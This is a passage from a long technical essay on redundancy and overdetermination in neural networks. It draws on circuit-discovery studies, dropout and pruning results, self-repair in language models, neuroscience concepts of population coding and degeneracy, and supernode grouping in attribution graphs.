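The proof supports the last assumption with a pigeonhole argument. If there are more possible circuits than distinguishable outputs, two circuits must produce nearly the same output. By the proof's count, GPT-2 small has 156 removable edges, so it has fewer than $2^{156}$ circuits of any given size. The bound on the number of distinguishable outputs is at least $2^{D}$, where $D$ is the number of prompts multiplied by the number of logits. Even with only two logits per prompt, the argument does not guarantee such a pair for 78 or more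 prompts. Two circuits that match each other may also both differ from the network, so the evidence for non-uniqueness has to come from the experiments.

### Different edges for the same computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether circuits that look different compute different things. In their copying task, a model reads a sequence of unrelated words in which a run of five words recurs, and must predict the word that followed the run the first time. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from rarer to very common, or from a mixture of all four. The researchers used ACDC to extract circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They took three samples for each of the five word conditions in each model, which gave 75 circuits.

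Circuits extracted from different samples of the same word-frequency band overlapped by 79 percent in the smallest model and 38 percent in the largest. Circuits from different bands overlapped by 76 and 37 percent. Most of the variation therefore came from using new words, not from changing their frequency.

Some edges appeared in only one condition, and on their own they never produced the right word. When the researchers added them to the edges common to all five conditions, they improved accuracy on the other conditions by 81 to 97 percent as much as on the condition they came from. The same number of random edges contributed only 1 to 3 percent. The single-condition edges therefore behave much like spare votes, since they give general support and the search can exchange some for others.

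The overlap figures still understate how similar the circuits are. Edges common to all five conditions recovered only 14 to 71 percent of a circuit's accuracy, but edges common to most conditions recovered at least 99 percent in the four larger models. This suggests that most of each circuit is stable and the remaining edges are interchangeable. The researchers also trained small transformers to use two rules that relied on different components, and the same tests detected the difference, so it is less likely that the tests missed separate mechanisms in the copying task.

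*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares circuits across examples, tasks and methods, using five models and six tasks with 1,000 examples each. An example's circuit was the top-scoring 10 percent of units, and a task's circuit was the units that appeared in at least half of its examples' circuits. The task circuit typically covered 89 percent of an example's circuit when the units were heads and whole MLPs, but 4 percent when they were neurons.

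The stable circuits of heads and MLPs, however, were hardly specific to their tasks. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. For circuits of neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. Two scoring methods also selected largely different heads and MLPs for the same task. Their circuits overlapped by 23 percent, while circuits that one of the methods found for different tasks overlapped by 56 percent.

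When few neurons are reused across examples, a list of neurons for a whole task can omit most of those that mattered for a particular answer. Low reuse does not by itself show redundancy, because each example might need its own neurons.

### What is left after removing the circuit

In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) found more consistent circuits. They compared prompts such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which calls for a person, with "The bridge was flooded by the", which calls for a thing. In four models, they ranked edges by estimated effect and kept the smallest set that restored at least 85 percent of the difference between the two kinds of prompt. That set contained 1.74 percent of the edges in Qwen3 4B and 7 to 13 percent in the other models. Circuits found using three different samples of prompts overlapped by 80 to 100 percent.

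Punzo and colleagues conclude that the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient. If so, the rest of each model contains no backup that can do the task without them. The other studies also found no such backup, although the discovery of many circuits for one task seems to suggest one. Removing a sheaf reduced GPT-2 to guessing, and removing any of the 75 copying circuits reduced accuracy to zero or almost zero.

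The running example shows how both results can hold. Restoring all 200 contributors raises the margin from −8 to 2, so restoring 170 of them recovers 85 percent of the difference. The other 30 cannot produce the answer on their own, so the circuit of 170 looks both sufficient and necessary, even though any other set of 170 would do equally well.

Removing a whole circuit can reveal a backup only if the two share no members. Any two winning coalitions in the running example share some, so this test cannot find the alternatives there. Finding the same circuit in repeated searches doesn't show that it is unique either. If some contributors were slightly stronger than others, a method that ranks them by effect would choose the same 170 every time. To find overlapping alternatives, an experimenter has to forbid or penalize part of the circuit and search again with the rest still available.

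## Dropout, overparameterization and scale as sources of redundancy

A search can find many overlapping circuits only if the network has redundant components. Nobody adds these deliberately, but researchers have suggested three reasons why training produces them. The first is dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training. The second is overparameterization, which means having many more adjustable weights than the network needs to fit its training data. The third is model size, though the evidence for it conflicts.

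### How dropout splits a weight between two units

*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) introduced dropout to stop networks from learning quirks of small training sets. For each training example, dropout switches off each hidden unit (a neuron between input and output) with probability one half. Because any other unit may be missing, each unit has to learn something useful alongside many different combinations of the others.

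A network with one input $x$ and two hidden units shows why dropout discourages reliance on a single unit. The units contribute $ax$ and $bx$ to the output, and the correct output is $x$. Without dropout, any $a$ and $b$ that add up to 1 give the correct output, including $a=1$ and $b=0$. Dropout removes each unit half the time and doubles the output of any unit that stays, which keeps the average output the same. This example uses $x=1$.

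- If one unit does all the work, the output is 2 when that unit stays and 0 when it drops out. It is wrong by 1 either way, so the expected squared error is 1.
- If the units share the work equally, the output is 2 when both stay, 1 when one stays and 0 when neither does. Half the time exactly one stays and the output is right, so the expected squared error is 1/2.

Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, derived the general formula. If each unit stays with probability $\theta$ and the average of $x^2$ is 1, then in this example

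$$\text{expected loss}=(1-a-b)^2+\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\,(a^2+b^2).$$

The first term is the ordinary error, and the second is the variance that dropout adds. For a given sum $a+b$, the second term is smallest when $a$ and $b$ are equal. At $\theta=1/2$ the best value for each is 1/3 rather than 1/2, because a smaller output also varies less. Mianjy and colleagues proved that in any linear network with one hidden layer, the weights that minimize this loss give every hidden unit equal strength. *On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization*, a 2019 follow-up, extended the analysis to deeper linear networks. Transformers are not linear, so the proofs are only suggestive for them.

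Splitting the work makes each unit weak, but it does not create a surplus. Removing one of the two units after training halves the output. A surplus exists only relative to a threshold, such as the 8 nats of opposition in the running example. Suppose we apply dropout to the supporting components in that example and hold the opposition fixed. If one component supplied all 10 nats of support, the answer would change half the time. With 200 components of 0.05 nats each, it changes about 0.3 percent of the time. Dropout therefore favors spreading support across many components and keeping a comfortable margin. But this doesn't make the answer equally robust to ablation, which does not double the surviving components, so 100 survivors supply only 5 nats against the 8 nats of opposition.

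### Redundancy in models trained without dropout

Dropout cannot be the only cause of redundancy. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a seven-billion-parameter language model trained without any form of dropout, including variants that skip whole layers. Ablating one attention layer often caused a later attention layer to contribute more to the answer, which partly made up for the loss. This compensation is a backup rather than a surplus of simultaneous votes, but it shows that a network can develop redundancy without having parts removed during training.

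Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) report in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* that most large language models now train without dropout. These models usually train on each text only once, so they have little opportunity to overfit it. When Liu and colleagues trained BERT, an older language model, and two Pythia models with different amounts of dropout, the versions without dropout performed best.

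Liu and colleagues also tried to change facts stored in the BERT models. An editing method that adjusts the weights worked slightly better on the model trained without dropout, while one that adjusts internal representations worked equally well on both. They suggest that dropout makes a model store several independent copies of a fact, which makes the fact harder to change. They did not look for the copies, so this is weak evidence that dropout adds to the redundancy that arises without it.

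### Why spare neurons end up sharing the work

A network with more weights than it needs can fit its training data in many ways, and the training procedure affects which one it learns. Suppose two neurons carry exactly the same signal, and the output is correct whenever their outgoing weights add up to 1. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly changes each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Both weights affect the error identically, so they change by the same amount at every step. If they start at 0.3 and −0.1, they end at 0.7 and 0.3, but if they start close to zero, they end almost equal. Weight decay, a common penalty on the squares of the weights, gradually removes the remaining difference.

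This pressure to share can disappear when the network also learns the neurons' incoming weights. A linear neuron that contributes an amount $a$ has the smallest sum of squared weights, $2|a|$, when its incoming and outgoing weights both have size $\sqrt{|a|}$. Two neurons that contribute $a/2$ each have the same minimum in total, so weight decay no longer favours sharing.

Components that share a task can also all be necessary, even when the network has spare capacity. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) describes small transformers that sort numbers. In one-layer models with two attention heads, either head was large enough to do the job alone, yet all 20 trained models lost most of their accuracy when one head was ablated.

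### Wide layers as many noisy copies

Some wide networks do develop redundant neurons. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (2021), Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues trained image classifiers with very wide final layers. They kept a random group of neurons in that layer, set the rest to zero and measured accuracy without retraining. When the task was to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, about 50 random neurons out of 512 were enough to classify almost all the training images. On two harder sets of photographs, it took about 100 neurons out of 512 and 200 out of 1,024.

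Doimo and colleagues call such groups clones. Each clone carries nearly all the information in the full layer, and the small differences between clones behave like independent random noise. Averaging over the clones reduces this noise. If $m$ clones report the same signal, each with independent noise of typical size $\sigma$, the noise in their average has size

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt m}.$$

Four times as many clones therefore halve the noise. The measured test errors fit this explanation. As Doimo and colleagues widened the layer, the gap between the network's error and that of a large ensemble of networks shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the width. The extra neurons are redundant in that a small group of neurons can work without them, but they make the network more accurate on new images.

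The 512-neuron layer has room for about ten separate clones of 50 neurons each, so it is closer to a firing squad, with each group sufficient on its own, than to an election that needs many votes to reach a quota. Results from zeroing neurons need the usual caution, because the zeroed neurons include those that opposed the answer.

Clones appeared only with weight decay and only after the network had learned to classify every training image correctly. One network reached this point at around epoch 160 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and its clones reached the same accuracy on their own over the next 20 epochs. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, even a network with a final layer of 8,192 neurons misclassified about 8 percent of the training images, and Doimo and colleagues found no clones. A language model that reads its training text once does not fit it perfectly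 either. The result is therefore good evidence that width can produce redundancy, but it may not explain the redundancy in language models.

### From single ablations to joint ones

Earlier researchers mostly inferred redundancy from ablations and pruning (permanently removing parts of a network). McGrath and colleagues cite 2018 work by Morcos and colleagues for the natural expectation that removing an important component should do substantial damage. In 2019, Michel and colleagues showed that individual attention heads can be removed with little loss, and in 2020, Dalvi and colleagues reported that redundancy was common in pretrained language models. But removing one head at a time does not distinguish an idle head from one that has a backup or is one of many voters.

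Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much later components compensate when an attention head is ablated. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit of the correct token and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the other 0.3 is self-repair. They found self-repair on ordinary text in models of several families and sizes, though it was usually incomplete and had more than one cause. One cause is that removing a head often shrinks the final vector, so the network's normalization step divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that this rescaling makes up for 30 percent of a head's direct contribution. Rescaling can make a head's contribution look smaller than it is, but it can't restore an answer that the ablation changed, because multiplying all the logits by the same positive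 number doesn't change which token ranks first.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that a joint test can identify backups much more reliably than removing heads one at a time. GPT-2 small has three main heads that copy the right name and eight documented backups. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone placed a true backup above another head about 60 percent of the time, little better than chance. Comparing the heads before and after removing the three main ones raised this to 94 percent. Like the search for backups that Mueller suggested, this method would still miss voters with fixed contributions.

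### Does redundancy grow with model size?

Several pruning studies suggest that larger models have more redundancy. *GPTailor* (2025) removed layers from models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the larger one kept more of its original performance. *Reduced Matrix Multiplication* (2026) skipped part of each model's arithmetic. Llama 3.1 70B stayed close to its full performance on most tests with 80 percent of the computation retained. Smaller models lost more, especially in mathematics and programming, although the trend varied between model families.

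*Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) found that OPT-30B and LLaMA-13B performed almost as well as before until pruning reached 50 to 60 percent. Newer, more efficient models such as Phi-3-mini and LLaMA-3.2-3B began to decline sooner. They are also smaller and were trained differently, so the comparison does not separate the effect of size from that of age or training. On some tasks, almost every model collapsed when pruning exceeded 40 to 50 percent, whatever its size.

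*Your Transformer Is Secretly Elastic* (2026) compares models of different sizes within the same family. Larger vision models tolerated more pruning. Among models that turn text into vectors, larger size improved tolerance modestly in the BGE family and inconsistently in Qwen3, and the choice of family mattered more than size. At 60 percent pruning, the paper's method beat an alternative by 8.3 points on Qwen3 4B and by 16.4 points on Qwen3 8B, so testing with only the weaker method would have underestimated how much pruning the larger model could tolerate.

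*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports the clearest contrary result. The researchers removed half of the eligible attention heads from models of different sizes. When that half included many of the most important retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, the remaining components compensated less in larger models. When the researchers chose the heads at random, compensation averaged close to zero and showed no steady trend with size. Larger models could still have more surplus votes, since a surplus requires no compensation.

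A trend can also appear or disappear depending on the unit of measurement. A model with 80 layers that can lose eight is no more redundant, proportionally, than one with 40 that can lose four. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) tested layer skipping in eight language models and found that those with a lower ratio of effective depth, by its measure, to total layers could skip more layers. The relationship was less reliable when the paper counted skipped layers as a fraction of the total.

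Bigger models often tolerate more pruning, but nobody has shown that their individual answers have more surplus support. In Oskin's measurements, the number of removals needed to change a token showed no clear trend with model size. Bayat Makou and colleagues found interchangeable circuits in all five of their models, from the smallest, with 70 million parameters, to the largest, with 1.4 billion.

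### Prunable on average, pivotal on one input

Pruning studies measure average performance over a dataset, whereas overdetermination is a property of one output. A network can therefore tolerate pruning without having overdetermined outputs, or the reverse. Suppose a network has 100 heads, and each head alone decides the answers to a different 1 percent of prompts. Removing any one head lowers accuracy by one percentage point, so every head would appear nearly dispensable in a pruning study. Yet none of the answers is overdetermined, because each has a pivotal head. Suppose instead that every prompt looks like the running example, with the same 200 supporters. No component is pivotal for any answer, but removing a fifth of the supporters eliminates the network's lead on every prompt.

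Real heads partly resemble the first case. Rushing and Nanda found that a head typically makes a large direct contribution on only a small share of tokens, so they measured self-repair on the 2 percent of tokens where each head contributed most. For a single head, compensation ranged from almost none on some tokens to more than the whole loss on others. The kind of text also matters. When *ElastiFormer* (2024) skipped heads and MLP layers in a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, performance deteriorated at different rates on mathematics and programming.

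A sudden drop in a pruning curve is ambiguous for the same reason. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) removed neurons from Qwen models specialized in mathematics or code and found that performance fell slightly at first, then much more steeply once more than about 15 to 20 percent of the neurons were gone. The running example would also show a sudden drop, when 20 percent of its supporters had been removed. But a method that removes the least useful neurons first would produce the same kind of drop if those neurons did nothing and all the others were essential.

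Tolerance of random pruning can be misleading too, because random pruning removes opponents along with supporters. Suppose, as before, that the opposition in the running example comes from a thousand small components. If we remove a random half of all 1,200 components, the margin falls from 2 nats to about 1, and the answer stays the same more than 99 percent of the time. But removing only supporters reduces the margin to zero after 40 removals, about 3 percent of the components.

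## Degeneracy and population coding in the brain

Brains also keep working after losing many of their parts, and neuroscientists use two concepts to describe causes spread over many weak contributors. In population coding, a group of neurons jointly represents a quantity that each neuron indicates only roughly. Degeneracy is the ability of different structures to do the same job.

### The population vector

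In the 1980s, Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues recorded neurons in the motor cortex of monkeys that were reaching for targets. Many neurons fired fastest when the arm moved in one particular direction, the neuron's preferred direction, and more slowly the further the movement turned away from it. If $\theta$ is the direction of movement and $\theta_i$ the preferred direction of neuron $i$, its firing rate is roughly

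$$r_i=b_i+k_i\cos(\theta-\theta_i),$$

where $b_i$ is its average rate and $k_i$ is how far the rate can rise or fall. This tuning is broad. A movement 30 degrees away from the preferred direction still produces 87 percent of the full increase, so one neuron's rate says little about where the arm is going. Georgopoulos and colleagues therefore combined the neurons into a population vector,

$$P=\sum_i (r_i-b_i)\,c_i,$$

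where $c_i$ is an arrow of length 1 in the neuron's preferred direction. The sum pointed close to the actual direction of movement.

Suppose four neurons can each rise or fall by 10 spikes per second, and the arm moves at 30 degrees.

| Preferred direction | Change in rate | Horizontal part | Vertical part |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0° | +8.66 | +8.66 | 0 |
| 90° | +5 | 0 | +5 |
| 180° | −8.66 | +8.66 | 0 |
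| 270° | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Sum | | 17.32 | 10 |

An arrow with these two parts points at exactly 30 degrees. Without the first neuron, the arrow points at 49 degrees. With 200 such neurons spread evenly, leaving out any one turns the arrow by at most 0.3 degrees.

Almost every neuron slightly changes the exact direction of the population vector, so the vector has no quota. A surplus appears only when we describe the effect more coarsely, for example as the hand landing within 10 degrees of the target. Likewise, in the running example, there was a surplus for the winning answer but not for the exact margin.

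An additive model fits a transformer better than it fits the brain. A transformer adds up its components' outputs. Georgopoulos and colleagues showed that an experimenter can read the direction of a movement from the sum of neurons' contributions, but this does not prove that the spinal cord computes it. The arithmetic neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found closely resemble a population code, because each is broadly tuned and the correct answer gets the most combined support where their ranges overlap.

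### When many voters count as few

Averaging over neurons also reduces noise, but only up to a point. In 1994, Ehud Zohary, Michael Shadlen and William Newsome tried to explain why monkeys judging the direction of moving dots did little better than some single neurons in their visual cortex. If the neurons' noise were independent, pooling hundreds of neurons should have made the monkeys far more accurate. Zohary and colleagues recorded pairs of neurons simultaneously and found that their spike counts tended to rise and fall together, with an average correlation of just 0.12.

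Even this weak correlation matters. If $m$ neurons each have noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $r$, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\big[1+(m-1)r\big].$$

The average is therefore only as reliable as that of

$$m_{\text{eff}}=\frac{m}{1+(m-1)r}$$

independent neurons. At $r=0.12$, ten neurons are worth 4.8 independent ones, fifty are worth 7.3, and 200 are worth 8.0. No number of neurons is worth more than $1/r$, or about 8.3.

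A transformer has no such noise when it runs, because the same prompt normally produces the same activations. The equivalent is variation between prompts. Suppose the 200 contributions in the running example average 0.05 nats, but each varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.05, while the opposition stays at 8. If they vary independently, the answer loses on about 0.2 percent of prompts. If every pair has a correlation of 0.12, it loses on about 29 percent. (Both figures assume that the total follows a bell curve.)

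Correlation does not change the quota on any one prompt. But correlated contributions may have a shared source, and ablating that source alone can change the answer. Suppose one earlier head feeds all 200 components, none of which is pivotal individually. If removing the head reduces each contribution by a quarter, support falls from 10 nats to 7.5 and the model's answer changes, so the head is pivotal.

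Larry Abbott and Peter Dayan showed in 1999 that correlation is not always harmful, because its effect depends on how the neurons' noise lines up with the signal. In a network, a fluctuation that strengthens supporters and opponents by the same total does not change the margin. The clones that Doimo and colleagues found in wide image classifiers behaved as if their noise were independent, so widening the layer kept improving accuracy. Other networks may gain less from width. *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (2025) cites a finding by Vedant Nanda and colleagues that a random sample of an intermediate layer's neurons supports later tasks almost as well as the whole layer, so most of the extra neurons add little new information.

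### Degeneracy and redundancy

*Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems* (Edelman and Gally, 2001) defines degeneracy as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output. In the genetic code, for example, different triplets of DNA letters can specify the same amino acid. Redundancy in the strict sense requires copies of the same element. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* illustrates the difference by comparing a boat with two identical engines, which has redundancy, to a boat with sails and oars, which has degeneracy.

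Degenerate and redundant systems respond differently when conditions change. A boat with sails and oars can still move without wind, but bad fuel stops both engines on a boat that has two. In *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, Paclet and Duprat (2026) argue that nobody can establish degeneracy by observing a system in one condition, because copies and non-copies behave alike there. They describe two mechanisms in a crab's stomach circuit that produce the same rhythm. A hormone affects the rhythm differently depending on which mechanism produces it, even though the hormone acts on the same electrical current in the same neuron. Input from a sensory neuron has similar effects in both cases. They conclude that the mechanisms are degenerate under the hormone and redundant under the sensory input, and they regard a system as degenerate only relative to an output and a perturbation.

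Paclet and Duprat also discuss a 2024 review by Albantakis and colleagues that makes a distinction very close to that between a firing squad and a vote. In the review, four inputs are redundant if each is strong enough to make a neuron fire alone. If the inputs are weaker and differ in strength, so that only certain combinations make the neuron fire, those combinations are degenerate. Paclet and Duprat object that the input neurons are the same in both cases and only the strength of their connections has changed. Whether that is a difference in structure depends on whether the connection counts as part of the element.

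Most voting-style overdetermination is degeneracy in the review's usage. The stricter test also requires that the components contribute differently on other prompts. The 200 equal components are redundant if they contribute equally on every prompt and degenerate if their contributions differ on some. Nikankin and colleagues' arithmetic neurons are degenerate by this test, since a neuron for even numbers and one for results between 150 and 180 both support 158, but only the second supports 157.

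### Measuring the difference

In *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks* (1999), Tononi, Sporns and Edelman quantified the distinction using mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They inject random noise into a subset of the elements and measure the mutual information between that subset and the output. Because the noise comes from outside, the mutual information reflects the elements' effect on the output.

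Let $I_k$ be this quantity averaged over all subsets of $k$ elements, out of $n$. Then

$$\text{redundancy}=n I_1-I_n,\qquad \text{degeneracy}=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big(I_k-\frac{k}{n}I_n\Big).$$

Redundancy is high when the elements' separate effects add up to more than their joint effect. Degeneracy is high when small groups of elements have more than their proportional share of the whole system's effect.

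If three switches each control a separate light, one switch carries 1 bit, two carry 2 and three carry 3, so redundancy and degeneracy are both 0. If all three switches control the same light, as on a staircase, any group of them carries 1 bit. Redundancy is then $3-1=2$, and degeneracy is $2/3+1/3+0=1$.

The second result is awkward because the staircase switches are interchangeable, and Paclet and Duprat write that a fully redundant system has no degeneracy. The formula does not give 0 here because there is no overlap to subtract at $k=1$, so that term always equals redundancy divided by $n$. Copies score low only compared with a richer system, because together they control so little. This fits a result that Paclet and Duprat report from Tononi and colleagues, in which a fully interconnected network had high redundancy and low degeneracy because all its units influenced the output in the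 same way.

Votes are a harder case. Suppose three components all support an answer, and noise switches each perturbed component off half the time while the others stay on. Taking the output to be whether the answer wins, the formulas give:

| Quota | $I_1$ | $I_2$ | $I_3$ | Redundancy | Degeneracy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 of 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.54 | −0.54 | −0.54 |
| 2 of 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.19 |
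| 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 2.46 | 1.27 |

The unanimous case gets the highest scores even though it has no surplus votes. The scores are higher when each component can change the output alone, which no component can do when the output is overdetermined. The negative values indicate synergy, an effect that elements have only in combination. If the output is instead the exact number of supporting votes, redundancy is 1.19 and degeneracy is 0.69 for every quota. Neither version measures how many more votes the answer had than it needed.

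The measures are also impractical for large networks. Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022), in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, computed degeneracy for random networks of ten on-off nodes. The calculation needs enough data to cover the network's possible states, and a network of 100 nodes has about $10^{30}$ of them. In 100-node networks, their entropy estimates reached a ceiling once they perturbed more than about 20 nodes.

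They found a second problem in the small networks. When the networks had no random activity of their own, cutting connections raised measured degeneracy, because isolated nodes stopped changing and the measure did not distinguish a constant output from a robust one. Once every node had a small chance of flipping at random, cutting connections lowered degeneracy, as expected.

### The same rhythm from different circuits

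The best-known demonstration of degeneracy in neuroscience comes from Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder, who in 2004 simulated the circuit behind the pyloric rhythm, a repeating pattern of activity that moves part of a crustacean's stomach. According to Paclet and Duprat, Prinz and her colleagues varied seven connection strengths and the internal properties of three types of neuron, which gave about twenty million versions of the circuit. They checked each version against fifteen criteria from recordings of real animals. About 2 percent met all fifteen, and some connection strengths in these versions differed by a factor of a hundred. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* adds that recordings from real animals confirmed that the animals produce the same rhythm despite structural differences.

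Paclet and Duprat point out that Prinz and colleagues simulated each version of the circuit in a single condition, so the study showed that many solutions exist but did not test whether they are equivalent. One connection also stayed weak in nearly all the working circuits, so not every connection could vary freely.

This result concerns alternatives *between* circuits. A single crab has one set of connection strengths, all of which may be necessary in that crab. The closest parallel in machine learning is a set of networks trained separately on the same task. Huang and colleagues (2025), whom Paclet and Duprat cite, compare such networks by how much their responses vary on inputs unlike the training data. This comparison resembles the hormone test, but it cannot show whether one network's answer had more support than it needed.

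In *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) measure how many independent ways a single trained network's weights can be changed with little effect on its outputs. They find the combinations of weight changes that affect the outputs most, rebuild the network from the top few, and count how many they need to recover its performance. In one experiment, small "student" networks learned to imitate a "teacher" network of fixed size. While the student was narrower than the teacher, each added neuron raised the number of combinations needed by 10.8. Beyond the teacher's width, each neuron raised it by only 1.7, despite adding 21 parameters. Pruning missed much of this redundancy, since the number of weights it had to keep continued to grow.

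Matveev and colleagues conclude that the slack is in combinations of weights spread over the whole network, so inspecting neurons or weights one at a time does not reveal it. They studied only small networks, and on handwritten digits the count kept growing with width. If the result holds for language models, counting surplus heads or neurons could underestimate a network's slack.

### What lesions taught

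Neuroscientists learned early that damage without visible consequences is hard to interpret. In the 1920s, Karl Lashley removed parts of rats' cortex and tested the animals in mazes. Their performance seemed to depend more on how much cortex he removed than on where he removed it, and he concluded that the parts were largely interchangeable. *Degeneracy and natural selection*, from How Emotions Are Made, calls that conclusion an error and attributes his results to degeneracy. In 1930, the psychologist Walter Hunter had offered a simpler explanation, that rats use several senses in a maze and a larger lesion damages more of them. A neural network's accuracy could likewise fall gradually under pruning because many components can do the same job, or because they do different jobs and heavier pruning removes more of them.

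A lesion can also appear harmless because nobody ran the right test. Paclet and Duprat recount that cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, long seemed to leave behaviour unchanged. In the 1960s, researchers presented information to one half of the brain at a time and found clear deficits. Earlier tests had missed them because patients could do ordinary tasks without the corpus callosum.

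A second lesion can sometimes restore a function lost to an earlier one. In 1966, James Sprague reported that cats with much of the visual cortex removed on one side ignored objects on the opposite side. When he then removed the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, on the undamaged side, the cats responded to those objects again. Sprague could not have found this by studying only single lesions, nor could Oskin have found the similar reversals in language models that way.

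Ay and Krakauer therefore distinguish a part's causal contribution to a network's function from the change that follows its removal. In 2004, Alon Keinan, Eytan Ruppin and colleagues introduced multi-perturbation Shapley analysis, a method of damaging many combinations of parts to find contributions that single lesions miss. Dixit and colleagues later applied it to artificial networks.

Researchers rarely have enough data to use this method on brains. Ten regions, each intact or damaged, have 1,024 possible combinations, but strokes tend to damage neighbouring regions together, and surgeons do not remove healthy tissue to supply the missing combinations. Patients also recover as the brain reorganizes, so a test weeks later measures both the damage and the adaptation to it. In animals, experimenters can temporarily switch off a region with cooling or drugs, but they still cannot repeat the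 same moment with the region on and off.

An artificial network removes these obstacles because the researcher can switch off exactly the components they choose and rerun the same prompt. The weights stay fixed, so any compensation happens within the run, where the researcher can measure it. Computer models of biological circuits allow the same precision. Paclet and Duprat describe a simulated spinal circuit that could still produce valid arm movements without feedback about muscle tension, but could not produce the three-part burst of muscle activity seen in fast movements.

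## Treating many weak contributors as one variable

Researchers who can switch off exactly the components they choose can measure all 200 contributions in the running example, but the result is a list of 200 small numbers. They often replace such a list with one coarse variable, such as the number of active components or their total contribution. If they treat total support as a single variable with a value of 10 nats, the answer depends on it, because lowering it to 8 removes the lead. They then have to decide which components to include in the variable and check that it behaves as a single cause.

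### Supernodes in attribution graphs

The best-known way of grouping components comes from a team at the AI company Anthropic. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates a language model's MLPs using features that are mostly inactive. For a single prompt, they then draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the likely outputs and "error nodes", which hold whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

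$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt with the attention patterns held fixed. A feature's input is the sum of its incoming edges. Even after a program removes the least influential parts, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

One of their prompts was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completed with "DAG". Three features were active on the word "Digital", each of which responds to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D matters for this prompt, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. The researchers therefore merged them into one "supernode". The procedure has four steps:

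1. The analyst labels each feature by looking at the text that activates it, the tokens it promotes and the features it connects to.
2. The analyst groups features that share whatever property matters for the prompt. Members should generally promote one another and push later nodes in the same direction.
3. A program calculates the edges between groups.
4. The analyst suppresses a whole group in the original model and checks whether later groups and the output change as the graph predicts.

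The third step adds up the contributions from members of the source group and averages the total over members of the target group. If six features each supply 5 percent of the input to every feature in another group, the edge between the groups is 30 percent. Sources too weak to notice individually can therefore become visible as a group.

In the second step, a person judges which features belong in a group for one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues included one feature in a Michael Jordan group even though it responds more strongly to the word "synergy". They tried clustering features automatically by output direction or connections, but no automatic method produced all the groups they needed.

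### Families of similar features

Graphs contain many similar features partly because of feature splitting. When researchers give a transcoder more features, it tends to replace a broad feature with several narrower ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve. They found none, and the features became less general as the transcoder grew. A variable for "about to write *during*" therefore has to cover a group of related features.

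A family can contain many features even though few of them contribute to a given output. The three "Digital" features were active together, so their contributions added up. But if a different "during" feature is active on each prompt, only one contributes at a time, and removing it could change the answer. A researcher has to check which features are active together before concluding that a family overdetermines an output.

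Fixed rules can replace some of the human judgement. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* groups features by how they respond to a small set of prompts about chosen concepts. According to a post on the method, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, the researcher first keeps the graph's most influential nodes, up to a set threshold, then runs the probe prompts and records each feature's activation. The researcher uses further thresholds to classify each feature's role and groups features with matching labels into a supernode. The researcher still chooses the probes and thresholds, but anyone can apply the same rules and get the same groups.

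A transcoder can also group features before an analyst sees them. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a transcoder trained separately on each layer produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. A cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer. Its graph is easier to read, but it hides a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce one another. If the original model contains that chain, the simpler graph misrepresents the mechanism.

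### A direction that many components write

A researcher can also measure what the components jointly write instead of listing them. Gao and Gao do this when many heads share a function, as with the writer heads that copy an example sentence's class to its label. They find the heads by patching between paired prompts, then describe the population by a direction in the residual stream. They test a direction by shifting the residual stream along it by the amount that separates the paired prompts, and comparing the effect with that of an equally large shift in a random direction.

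The writers turned out to use a single direction for each task, the same one for both labels. If $u$ is that direction and $h$ is the residual stream at the label, the coarse variable is

$$z=u\cdot h=\sum_i u\cdot a_i+\text{the rest},$$

where the $a_i$ are the outputs of the writer heads and "the rest" is everything else in the stream. The formula weights each component by how far its output points along $u$, and components that point the other way count negatively. Nobody needs a cutoff for membership. The sum resembles the population vector in neuroscience.

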